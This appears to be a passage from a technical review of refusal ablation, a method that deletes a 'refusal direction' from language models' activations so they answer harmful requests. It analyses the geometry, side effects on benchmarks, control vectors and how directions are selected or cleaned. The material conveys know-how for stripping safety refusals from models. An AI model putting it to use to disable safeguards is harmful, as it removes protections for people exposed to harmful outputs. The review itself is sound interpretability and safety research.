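Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an overlap of about 0.01 in size, so with r·x = 10 the change would be about 0.1. Small changes to many components can add up, so this doesn't show that nearly everything in the model is safe. For 4,096 perpendicular reading directions, which together cover the whole space, the squares of the changes sum to (r·x)², here 100, whichever way r points. Each input changes by about 0.16 if r overlaps equally with all of them, but if r coincides with one of them, that input changes by 10 and the others don't change.

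Some support exists for using the overlap between features as a guide to how much an edit affects other computations. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that editing one feature distorts the output less when the features are closer to perpendicular, and a small numerical example is consistent with this result.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested a similar idea in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of its judgement of whether a statement was true. They set those neurons to a range of values and measured how 81 later units responded. Units whose input weights aligned better with the neurons' output tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. For 68 of the 81, the response was reliable and roughly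 proportional to the change within the neurons' natural range of values, and levelled off beyond it.

Alignment predicted which responses would be larger, but not their exact size or whether they would help or hinder the judgement. The experiment also covers only one task and single neurons, so it is encouraging for the formula but does not test refusal ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that setting a signal to zero changes it by a different amount for each prompt, which the experimenter doesn't choose. The same is true of directional ablation. Its formula is the same for every prompt, but the amount it removes, r·x, may be large for a question about poisons and close to zero for one about poetry.

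### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a deletion at one point in the network. Arditi and colleagues deleted the direction at every token in every layer, once after the attention block and once after the feed-forward block.

Repeating the deletion keeps the stream free of any component along r, but it doesn't undo the other changes that the blocks make in response. A block that gets a different input writes a different output, and any part of that difference perpendicular to r stays in the stream. If 30 layers each write an extra 0.1 along some direction w, a later reading along w shifts by 3, as much as in the first example, even if w has no overlap with r. Attention also carries changes from one token to later ones, and once one word of the answer differs, that word becomes part of the input for the rest.

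Normalization adds another effect. Before a block reads the stream, most current models divide the vector by roughly its own length. Ablation shortens the vector, so the same division leaves the remaining components larger than before, by a factor of

k = |x| / √(|x|² − (r·x)²).

If x has length 20 and r·x = 10, the edit shortens x to 17.3 and k is 1.15. A component that reads along a direction perpendicular to r therefore gets an input about 15% larger than in the unedited model. If x has length 100 and r·x is still 10, the increase is only 0.5%.

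Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that disabling an attention head can make the final normalization amplify the rest of the residual stream. When they set the output of one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, to zero, this happened on every token they examined, though they examined only the tokens where that head mattered most.

In self-repair, the rest of a model partly makes up for a missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of such repair. Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5% in their experiments,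 but they mostly replaced a signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector.

Compensation for the same missing head could also vary from almost complete on one token to almost none on another, and sometimes the model predicted the next word better without the head. In refusal ablation, later layers can't restore the component along r, because the edit removes it again each time. They can still compensate along other directions, so the answer may change little even when much has changed inside the model.

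Finally, components respond non-linearly. Consider a neuron that passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A drop of 3 in its input has quite different results depending on where it starts:

| Input before | Input after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| −4 | −7 | 0 | 0 |

The overlap is the same in all three rows, but the output falls by 3, by 1 or not at all.

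### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Deleting r can affect a direction perpendicular to it, even though the two don't overlap. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with two refusal directions. The first was the ordinary difference in means, and they found the second by gradient descent, requiring it to be exactly perpendicular to the first.

Researchers ran 128 harmful instructions through the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and measured, at every layer, the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and each of two directions. They then deleted one direction and measured the similarity to the other again. In the later layers, the activations aligned less with the remaining direction, whichever one was deleted. Other models gave similar results.

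The cosine with the second direction became smaller in magnitude because later blocks wrote less along that direction once r was deleted. The deletion alone should have made it slightly larger, since removing r shortens the vector without changing its component along a perpendicular direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Let x be the activation at some layer in an ordinary run, and let x₋ₐ be the activation at the same layer when direction a has been absent from the start. Directions a and b are representationally independent if, at every layer in a chosen set,

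cos(x, b) = cos(x₋ₐ, b) and cos(x, a) = cos(x₋ᵦ, a).

Deleting either direction must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations. This requirement covers any effect, whether linear or nonlinear, that passes through intermediate layers.

Exact equality is an ideal, since the shortening changes the cosine a little even before any later layer is affected. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that came close by penalizing the squared differences over the first 90% of layers. This search produced the refusal directions mentioned earlier, which barely affect one another or the difference in means. Each suppressed refusal much better than a random vector did, although those found later were less effective. In the small Gemma model, deleting four or more of these directions together worked better than deleting the difference in means.

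So two directions can be independent, but checking this requires running the edited model, because the angle between the vectors isn't enough to establish it. Independence also depends on the prompts, and Wollschläger and colleagues used harmful ones. Two directions that don't affect each other on requests for malware might interact on questions about medication.

Their result shows the limits of geometric evidence more than it measures side effects. Both directions control refusal, so it isn't surprising that suppressing refusal through one weakens the other. A direction for arithmetic or politeness may have no such connection, but a cosine of zero wouldn't establish that. In Llama 3.1, refusal and moral judgement had low overlap, yet the model still lost accuracy on moral questions.

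A large overlap is therefore a good reason to test for a particular side effect, but a small overlap doesn't reliably rule it out.

### Why deletion disturbs harmless text less than subtraction

Subtracting the difference in means also stops models refusing. Arditi and colleagues compared this with deleting the direction in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The two methods were about equally effective, with identical refusal scores and safety scores that differed by 0.01.

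To see how much each method affected the model's other behavior, they measured its loss on ordinary text. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next word, so lower is better. They used a general collection made up largely of web pages (the Pile), example answers from Alpaca, and the unedited model's own answers to Alpaca instructions.

| Text | Unedited | Deleted | Subtracted |
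|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.441 |
| The Pile | 2.348 | 2.362 | 2.469 |
| Alpaca answers | 1.912 | 1.944 | 1.912 |

On the model's own answers, deletion raised the loss by 0.018 from a starting value of 0.195, and subtraction raised it by 0.246, nearly 14 times as much. The typical probability of each token fell from about 82% to 81% with deletion and to 64% with subtraction.

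The other 12 models show the same pattern on their own answers. Across all 13, the increase ranged from 0.003 to 0.068 for deletion and from 0.102 to 0.599 for subtraction.

An example explains most of the gap. Suppose harmful prompts have an average projection of 12 on r and harmless prompts have an average of 2. The difference in means then has length 10.

- Subtraction moves every activation by −10. The harmful average lands on 2, where harmless prompts normally are, but the harmless average goes to −8, where the model may never have operated before.
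- Deletion sends both averages to 0. The harmless average moves by only 2.

Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount along r, while deletion removes only each activation's own component along r. Deletion has the advantage as long as harmless activations lie fairly close to zero along r. If the harmful and harmless averages were 32 and 22 instead, subtraction would still move harmless prompts by 10, but deletion would move them by an average of 22. Something like this may have happened in the recurrent model that produced gibberish after ablation. Marshall and colleagues inspected its activations and found that deletion was a much stronger intervention there than in Llama 2.

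The comparison between subtraction and deletion has a few weaknesses. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the whole vector at a single layer, and a shorter one might have suppressed refusal with less damage. On the Alpaca answers, subtraction left Llama 3's loss unchanged while deletion raised it, and the loss was also lower after subtraction than after deletion in three other Llama models. But other people or models wrote those answers, so an edit can lower the loss just by moving a model towards their style. Arditi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a low Alpaca loss after fine-tuning. The model's own answers are therefore the better test of how far an edit has moved it.

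An average loss increase of 0.018 could mean that every token became slightly less likely, or that 99 tokens in 100 stayed the same and the hundredth fell to a sixth of its former probability. If that token was "probably" or "not", the answer might change a good deal. The loss figures support deletion over subtraction, but they can't show that deletion leaves behaviour on harmless prompts intact.

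### What a random-direction control can rule out

An edited model might behave differently because of the particular direction deleted, or because deleting any direction at every layer disrupts the model. Researchers separate these explanations with a random-direction control, in which they make the same edit with a random unit vector and check whether the behaviour changes in the same way.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a clear example that doesn't involve refusal. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes responded to questions involving a conflict of values by asking the user to clarify. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for this behavior, deleted it at all 80 layers, and tested the edited model on 50 prompts not used to find the direction. They then swapped the two halves of their data and repeated the test.

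| Edit | Clarifying responses, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Real direction deleted | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction deleted | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Evidently, not just any deletion would cause the drop. The random deletions still changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in the first test and 44 in the second, so an auditor who counted every altered answer as a side effect would have counted most of them even for a meaningless edit. The relevant evidence is a consistent change across the answers.

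Other measurements confirm that deleting a random direction is a weak control because it removes very little. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that the directions it studied accounted for between 1.6% and 4.8% of the variation in activations, while random ones accounted for 0.05% to 0.26% on average. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which covers 472 concept-model pairs, deleting the concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average. Deleting a random direction reduced it only by the tiny amount expected by chance, so deleting a real concept's direction would almost certainly have a larger effect.

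One remedy is to make the random edit as large as the real one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) did this for a direction linked to visual training in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. The real direction had an effect of 15.2 percentage points. Twenty random directions, scaled to remove the same length from each activation, averaged −1.9 points, and none came close to 15.2. The drawback is that a scaled edit can remove more than is there. If an activation has a component of 0.2 along a random direction and the edit removes 10, the component becomes −9.8, whereas deletion would leave it at 0. Like subtraction, this can push the activation to an unnatural value.

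A direction can have a larger effect than random directions without being the only one that works. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with a user's false beliefs. They compared it with 960 other vectors, scaling each so that it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount. None of the 320 random vectors had as large an effect as the real one, but they had 26.5% of its effect on average. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91%.

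Testing random vectors could not have revealed this, because nearly all of them had a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero with the real one. The experiment tested steering rather than deletion, and only one behaviour at one layer, so the percentages may not carry over. The general point should still apply, which is that many neighbouring directions may produce most of the chosen one's effect, but not necessarily the same side effects.

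A control vector that more closely resembles the real one is a harder test. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) argues that uniformly random directions are a doubtful baseline because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. It uses differences between real activations instead. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) similarly builds control vectors from randomly paired activations, so that they differ from its concept vectors only in meaning.

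Such controls can also fail in the opposite way, by containing the concept they are meant to exclude. Luo and colleagues built one set by randomly reversing some of the example pairs used to compute their steering vector before averaging them. This should have removed the concept, but a quarter of the resulting vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the original, and all four had a cosine above 0.8 with it. Researchers who use such controls need to report how similar they are to the vector being tested. Otherwise, they may dismiss a real effect because the control contains the same concept.

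Even a well-matched control can't show whether a side effect of refusal ablation comes from removing refusal itself. Suppose an edited model gives more confident medical advice, and deleting control directions of similar size has no such effect. The change then comes from deleting the refusal vector, but the cause may be a topic or tone that the vector picked up from its prompts. To separate those from refusal, researchers would have to rebuild the vector from different prompts and see whether the side effect remains.

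## How the extraction method affects what else is removed

Some side effects may come from unrelated content that a refusal vector picks up from the prompts used to extract it, and a better-built vector might avoid those side effects. Researchers can vary the prompts, the token position and layer where they record activations, the test a candidate vector must pass, and the number of vectors they delete.

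### Prompts, token position and layer

Most of the harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues give as examples ask for instructions or a guide, for instance on how to cheat in online exams. Their harmless examples ask for things like a Memorial Day speech, the syntax of a short sentence, or two benefits of going to college. The two sets seem to differ in subject and in the kind of answer requested, as well as in harm.

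The token position affects what the extracted vector represents. Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and the coming refusal at the end of the chat template. In the 2024 experiments, the vector came from the last template token for nine of the 13 models. For the smaller Yi and both Llama 3 models, it came from the first template token, next to the instruction, so these three vectors may represent harmfulness more strongly than the others.

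The choice of layer may add to this problem in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Its vector came from layer 12 of 32, around the depth where Chua and colleagues found that the two directions nearly coincide in the closely related Llama 3.1. In Llama 3 itself, Zhao and colleagues induced the most refusals with their harmfulness direction at layer 9 and with their refusal direction at layer 11. A search for the most effective vector is therefore likely to end up at a layer where both directions are strong.

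### The 2024 selection rule

The smaller Llama 3 model had 160 candidate vectors, one for each combination of layer and template token. For each model, Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests that they had not used to build the vectors.

To save time, they didn't generate full answers. They took the probability p that the model would start its answer with a typical refusal opening, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and converted it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 when p is 0.5. A candidate had to meet three conditions:

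- Adding it had to raise the average log-odds of refusing harmless requests above 0.
- Deleting it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities at the end of harmless requests nearly unchanged, with an average KL divergence below 0.1.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

Among the candidates that met all three conditions, they chose the one whose deletion most reduced the log-odds of refusing harmful requests.

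The layer condition excludes vectors that would only block the opening words of a refusal. In Llama 3, that opening is the single token "I", so blocking it could also disrupt harmless answers that start with "I". But the condition also excludes layer 27, where Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 3.1.

The KL condition is the most directly relevant to side effects. The 13 accepted vectors had KL divergences between 0.014 and 0.092, with eight above 0.06. For comparison, if a model has two possible next tokens, lowering the probability of the likelier one from 0.9 to 0.72 gives a divergence of about 0.1.

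The 2024 edits therefore had small side effects partly because of how their directions were selected. When Wollschläger and colleagues applied the same rule to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, only one candidate both induced refusal and stayed under the KL limit. They report that most candidates in many models, especially Qwen2.5 models, changed answers to harmless prompts too much. Anyone who takes a difference in means from an arbitrary layer without applying this rule has little reason to expect side effects as small as those in the 2024 paper.

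However, the rule selects a candidate with a divergence of 0.09 over one with 0.01 if the first suppresses refusal slightly better, so Arditi and colleagues may have passed over more specific, less invasive vectors.

Their test requests also included few difficult cases. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, and the researchers dropped any that the model seemed likely to refuse, which would have removed borderline requests. They later used other Alpaca instructions to compare the original and edited models' answers and to measure loss on the models' own text. Good results on those instructions are partly a confirmation that the filter worked. The standard benchmarks are more independent evidence, because the filter didn't use them.

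Passing such a filter doesn't guarantee small side effects either, because it checks only the first token of an answer. Young selected edits under the same KL divergence limit of 0.1, and one of them lowered the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4's average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding by 21.4 percentage points. That edit was a variant adapted to models that rescale each block's output, so the 2024 edits may not have lowered scores as much, but the limit would not have revealed it if they had.

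### Training a direction to leave harmless answers alone

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent, as in their search for cones, to find a direction that suppresses refusal when deleted and induces it when added. To limit side effects, they included a KL penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. The penalty covers the last token of the prompt and 29 tokens of the unedited model's answer, while the 2024 filter covers only the last prompt token. The search can also find directions that no subtraction of averages would produce.

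For comparison, they computed the difference in means from the same expanded prompt set and trained the new direction at the layer that this vector came from. They then deleted each vector and ran TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The last column below is the share of the drop in score that the trained direction avoided:

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means deleted | Trained direction deleted | Drop avoided |
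|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

The trained direction did better in all seven models and avoided 40% of the drop on average. The gap of 0.3 points in the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 is too small to mean much, but several others are 2 to 5 points. In every model, the two directions' scores for answering harmful requests were within 2.3 points of each other, so a weaker effect on refusal doesn't explain the improvement.

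This is the best evidence that some of the side effects are avoidable. The researchers trained the direction on everyday harmless instructions, and the benefit carried over to quite different questions.

Results on three other benchmarks, covering science questions, school mathematics and exam knowledge, are less clear. In 14 of 21 comparisons, the trained direction changed the score less than the difference in means did. The 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 is missing from one table of these side effects, and in that model the trained direction lowered two of the three scores more than the difference in means did. Most changes were under 2 points with either vector, so there was little damage for the trained direction to reduce.

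The experiment doesn't show what the trained direction leaves out. The direction could carry less information about topic or tone, or it could overlap less with directions that TruthfulQA scores happen to depend on.

### Removing named concepts from the vector

By contrast, Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, lists in advance what the vector should not contain. The list includes skills such as logic, mathematics and coding, and features of style such as sentiment and the grammar of negative commands.

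The cleaning has three steps:

1. For each concept, compute a difference in means from two small sets of typically 10 to 15 prompts each, one with the concept and one without. This gives concept vectors a₁ to a_K.
2. Find the weights w₁ to w_K that best reproduce the raw refusal vector v as a combination of the concept vectors.
3. Subtract that combination: v' = v − (w₁a₁ + … + w_K a_K).

The calculation of the weights includes a penalty on large values, so the subtraction usually leaves a little of each concept behind.

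In the earlier four-coordinate example, the raw vector was (2, 2, 1, 4), for harmfulness, topic, tone and refusal. If the list contains topic and tone, the cleaned vector is (2, 0, 0, 4). The nurse's question about a drug dose, (0, 2, 0, 0), has no component along the cleaned vector, so the edit no longer changes that question. But harmfulness was not on the list, so deleting the cleaned vector still removes it along with refusal, taking the average harmful prompt from (2, 2, 1, 4) to (0, 2, 1, 0).

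Cristofano tested the method on five models and compared it with what the paper calls standard ablation. The paper measured KL divergence for the first generated token and perplexity, both on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower values mean better prediction.

| Model | KL, standard | KL, cleaned | Perplexity change, standard | Perplexity change, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
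| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.622 | 0.018 | +1.568 | +0.028 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.088 | 0.044 | +0.431 | −0.024 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.337 | 0.016 | +0.658 | +0.004 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.097 | 0.018 | +0.050 | +0.060 |
| Ministral-14B | 0.723 | 0.026 | +1.000 | +0.040 |

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the divergence fell by a factor of 47, from 2.088 to 0.044, and neither edited model refused any of the harmful test prompts. Taken at face value, these results mean that nearly all the divergence came from unwanted content in the raw vector.

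However, the standard edit is a weak baseline. Cristofano doesn't describe its settings or say whether its vector had to pass a filter, and four of its five divergences are above the 2024 limit of 0.1. This comparison is rough because the texts and the exact KL formula differ from those used in 2024, but the loss figures show the same pattern. The standard edit raised the average loss by about 0.2 in Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.07 in Qwen3-VL-4B, while Arditi and colleagues' edits to 13 models never changed the loss on the Pile by more than 0.03. Their uncleaned vectors also had divergences of 0.014 to 0.092, not far from the 0.016 to 0.044 of the cleaned ones. Careful selection might therefore have achieved much of what Cristofano attributes to cleaning.

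The cleaning also seems to have changed the vector very little. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-2B, the concept vectors accounted for about 3.5% of the raw vector's variance. If that means 3.5% of its squared length, the raw and cleaned vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. The removed part could still matter if activations have a large component in its direction. If the raw vector has length 1, the removed part has a length of about 0.19, so it would add about 19 to the projection of an activation whose component in that direction is 100.

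But unlike ordinary ablation, the new method also scales the strength of the edit by layer and repeats the procedure with any prompts that the model still refuses. A researcher would have to rerun the whole procedure without cleaning to show that cleaning caused the improvement.

To check the model's skills, Cristofano measured perplexity on worked mathematics problems and on code. After the cleaned edit, perplexity rose by at most 0.04, and it fell in eight of the ten comparisons, once by more than 1 point. Lower perplexity is usually better, but a drop that large is still a change beyond the removal of refusal. The paper gives these figures only for the unedited and cleaned models, so we can't tell whether standard ablation would have done worse. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given solution, and a model can do this well without being able to find the solution itself.

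Whether an edit counts as clean also depends on who writes the list. Cristofano includes "epistemic uncertainty" among the refusal-related concepts that the edit is meant to target rather than protect. After the first passes, one model shifted from saying it could not allow something towards saying it didn't know, and further passes removed most of the "didn't know" signal too. The evaluation also counted hedging as a failure if the user would have to ask again. The method could therefore protect a model's mathematical ability while making it less likely to say when it doesn't know something, and none of the reported measures would detect this.

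### Matching prompts by topic

A more direct way to keep topic out of the vector is to compare harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tried this with Qwen3.5-2B. Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless prompts to match. The harmless prompts for hacking, for example, were about defensive security and network administration. Petrov built one direction from each category and, for comparison, also built directions using 400 everyday prompts as the harmless set.

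The test used ten harmful prompts, all of which the unedited model refused. With the everyday prompts, Petrov could remove all ten refusals by editing any one of six layers. With the matched prompts, at least nine refusals remained at every layer and strength reported. Making the nine matched directions perpendicular to one another left all ten refusals in place.

Standard ablation scales the vector to length 1 before deleting it, so the vector's original length doesn't affect the edit. For example, the vector (2, 2, 1, 4) has length 5, and a vector a tenth as long, (0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4), has length 0.5. Dividing each by its length gives the same r = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8), and so the same edit. Petrov's explanation therefore doesn't work for standard ablation. It assumes that matching cancels the large difference in topic and leaves a vector about a tenth as long, too short for its deletion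 to have a noticeable effect.

Length could matter only if the software skipped this scaling. With a raw vector v and a strength w, the edit would then be

x' = x − w v(v·x),

which removes w|v|² times the component along v. A vector a tenth as long would have a hundredth of the effect, as the explanation requires. But the longer vectors would then cause trouble of their own. With |v| = 5 and w = 0.5, the edit would remove 12.5 times the component, pushing activations far past zero. Petrov's gentlest successful edits changed harmless answers by a KL divergence of only about 0.005, which would be surprising after such an overshoot. The software probably did scale the vectors, or the everyday prompts happened to give vectors with a length close to 1.

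The perpendicular directions are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. They came from singular value decomposition, which normally returns vectors of length 1, yet they had no effect. Petrov suggests that giving all nine the same strength diluted the one that contained most of the refusal signal. But in the ablation formula, deleting eight other perpendicular directions doesn't weaken the deletion of that one. Dilution would occur only if the software divided a fixed total strength among all nine.

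A short difference can also be measured in the wrong direction, which scaling doesn't fix. An average over a limited number of prompts contains sampling error, and the shorter the true difference, the more that error changes the measured direction. Suppose the error has length 0.5 and is perpendicular to the true difference. The measured vector's cosine similarity with the true difference is 0.995 if the true difference has length 5, but only 0.71 if it has length 0.5. With an average of about 53 harmful prompts per category, the matched vectors may simply have been noisy, and more prompts would help.

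Noise may not be the full explanation either. Petrov compared the directions with activation differences from 18 more pairs of prompts, each with one refused and one answered on the same topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 for the directions from everyday prompts and 0.60 for the perpendicular matched ones. That gap seems too small to account for the difference between complete success and complete failure.

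The topic content in the vector may also help suppress refusal. A later layer might trigger refusal partly because a request is about hacking. Ablating a vector that contains the topic would then suppress refusal by removing information that layer uses, while ablating a matched vector would leave that information in place. Petrov describes the topic part as inert, but reports no experiment that deletes it alone. If that description is wrong, some of the apparent contamination also helps the edit work.

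The result comes from one small model, and most of its layers use a different attention mechanism from the models in the 2024 experiments. Each edit was to a single layer, whereas the 2024 edit acts on all of them. A classifier also found that many of the everyday prompts overlapped with the harmful categories.

Other work suggests that vectors extracted from matched prompts usually still affect refusal. Son and colleagues used prompts matched in topic and format, scaled the resulting directions to length 1, and added them to three specially trained models. Refusals of answerable questions generally increased, most strongly in the Llama model. The overlap pattern between safety and knowledge refusals also held in two newer models and in a second matched set of prompts. The vector that Arditi and colleagues built in 2023 from similarly worded requests about bombs and pies also worked in Llama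 2.

These results make it unlikely that matched prompts fail in general. But Son and colleagues only added their directions, and the 2023 requests had different topics. It is still unclear whether deleting a topic-matched vector can suppress refusal with fewer side effects.

### One vector or several

Deleting more directions at full strength can only remove more of an activation x. For perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_k, the removed part has a squared length of (b₁·x)² + … + (b_k·x)², and each extra vector adds a term that is zero or positive. Side effects depend on whether the extra terms contain refusal or something else.

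According to Petrov's analysis, the first of the nine perpendicular directions should contain most of the refusal signal, and the other eight should mainly contain differences between topics. Deleting all nine would then remove a good deal of topic content but affect refusal only slightly more than deleting the first alone. Young similarly warns that deleting each additional direction removes some of the model's capacity.

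Deleting more directions doesn't always cause larger side effects, though, so the number of directions is a weak guide to how specific an edit is. Petrov cites an earlier study in which deleting several directions changed harmless answers less than deleting the single difference-in-means direction did, at the same level of refusal. That could happen if several well-chosen directions can each be deleted less strongly, or if a single average is a poor summary of varied prompts.

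### How much of the reach is avoidable

Side effects on everyday text seem largely avoidable. The selected 2024 vectors and Cristofano's cleaned vectors both changed the loss on such text very little. Large disturbances, such as a divergence of 2.088, are better evidence of a poorly chosen vector or setting than of an unavoidable effect of removing refusal.

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, about 60% of the drop remained even after Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction to limit side effects. A better search might reduce the drop further, so 60% is an upper estimate of the unavoidable share. However, their experiments with the strength of the KL penalty suggest a limit to such reductions. In the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5, a stronger penalty at first reduced the average loss on four benchmarks while barely weakening the suppression of refusal, but beyond a certain point suppression fell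 sharply. Either no single direction could both suppress refusal and keep side effects that low, or the search could no longer find one.

Some of the remaining effects may come from refusal itself, because safety and knowledge refusals share a large component. Son and colleagues found cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between the safety and knowledge directions at the layer where the two are most similar. Deleting the safety direction at that layer from an activation that lies along the knowledge direction would reduce its projection onto the knowledge direction by the square of the cosine, or 49% to 62%, though later blocks may compensate.

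An editor could add knowledge refusal to the list of protected concepts and subtract it from the refusal vector, as Cristofano does with logic and coding. But this would also remove the component that knowledge and safety refusals share, and ablating the remaining vector might no longer suppress safety refusals.

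## Effects on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness tests

If a refusal vector carries content that a model uses for other tasks, deleting it could make the model know less, reason worse or repeat more falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues tested for this by running six standard tests on all 13 models before and after the edit.

Five of the tests list possible answers, and the score depends on the probabilities that the model gives them:

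- MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects.
- ARC has school science questions.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The 2024 study used a 400-question sample.
- WinoGrande asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to.
- TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions.

The sixth, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems in words. The model writes out its working, and only the final answer counts.

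### Small changes on most tests

The table gives the changes in percentage points after weight orthogonalization:

| Test | Average change | Range | Models whose score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 | 9 of 13 |
| ARC | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 | 9 of 13 |
| HellaSwag sample | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 | 7 of 13 |
| WinoGrande | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 | 8 of 13 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 | 10 of 13 |
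| TruthfulQA | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 | 13 of 13 |

Outside TruthfulQA, Arditi and colleagues could not distinguish most of these changes from noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a one-point change is weak evidence of a real effect.

The two reported exceptions are the 7-billion-weight Qwen and the 34-billion-weight Yi. Qwen fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a drop of about 83 problems, and from 56.8 to 54.8 on MMLU. Yi lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande. Without the 7-billion-weight Qwen, the average change on GSM8K is −0.3 points.

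Nothing in the selection of Qwen's vector indicated that this would happen. Its KL divergence on harmless prompts was 0.069, below the limit of 0.1. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had the highest divergence, 0.092, yet its MMLU score did not change and its GSM8K score fell by 0.3.

The researchers also ran the tests without chat templates, to match a public leaderboard of the time. But the refusal vectors came from template tokens, and people normally use these models through a template, so the effect in an ordinary chat could be larger or smaller than in these tests.

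### Mathematics scores depend on the edit

Larger losses appear in Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*. Young tried four editing programs on 16 models, but only three of the models have test scores from both before and after an edit. One program searches for the layers and strengths that give few refusals and a low KL divergence. Two others apply a fixed recipe once. The GSM8K results were:

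| Model | Original score | Tuned by search | Fixed recipe A | Fixed recipe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | −4.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9 | −18.8 | +1.5 | −0.4 |

The largest gain (1.5 points) and the largest loss (18.8 points) both come from Yi, but only the loss is larger than the noise. Under the tuned edit, Yi lost about 1.5 points each on MMLU and HellaSwag, so the damage was mostly to its mathematics.

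Young suggests that the model's mathematical reasoning may overlap with its representation of refusal. The other two edits of Yi, which used fixed recipes, are evidence against this if they suppressed refusal, because an unavoidable overlap should have made them lower the score too. It is uncertain whether they did suppress it, because Young counted remaining refusals only after the tuned edit (25 in 100 harmful prompts for Yi). The fixed recipes may have done less damage partly because they removed less refusal.

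Some of the loss may also come from formatting. Young used strict matching, which marks a correct answer wrong if the model doesn't follow the layout of the examples. Reading a sample of the failed answers would show how often this happened.

A different kind of edit had a similar effect on another model. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026) describes a method that shifts and reshapes one layer's activations on harmful prompts to match the average and spread of those on harmless prompts, instead of deleting a direction. In the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, MMLU fell by only 0.3 points, but the GSM8K mathematics score fell by nearly a quarter, from 28.0 to 21.4. The researchers nevertheless describe performance as comparable to the original's. In the 2024 study, deleting one direction from the same model had lowered its GSM8K score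 by 0.3 points. The two teams' test set-ups differed, since their original scores are about 8 points apart, but the contrast again suggests that the edit, rather than the removal of refusal as such, caused the loss.

Other ways of removing refusal can do more damage than abliteration. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), which compares abliteration with fine-tuning on examples and with reinforcement learning in two models, reports that abliteration had relatively localized effects on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, abliteration often left scores on standard tests closer to the original model's than reinforcement learning did, and fine-tuning did the most damage.

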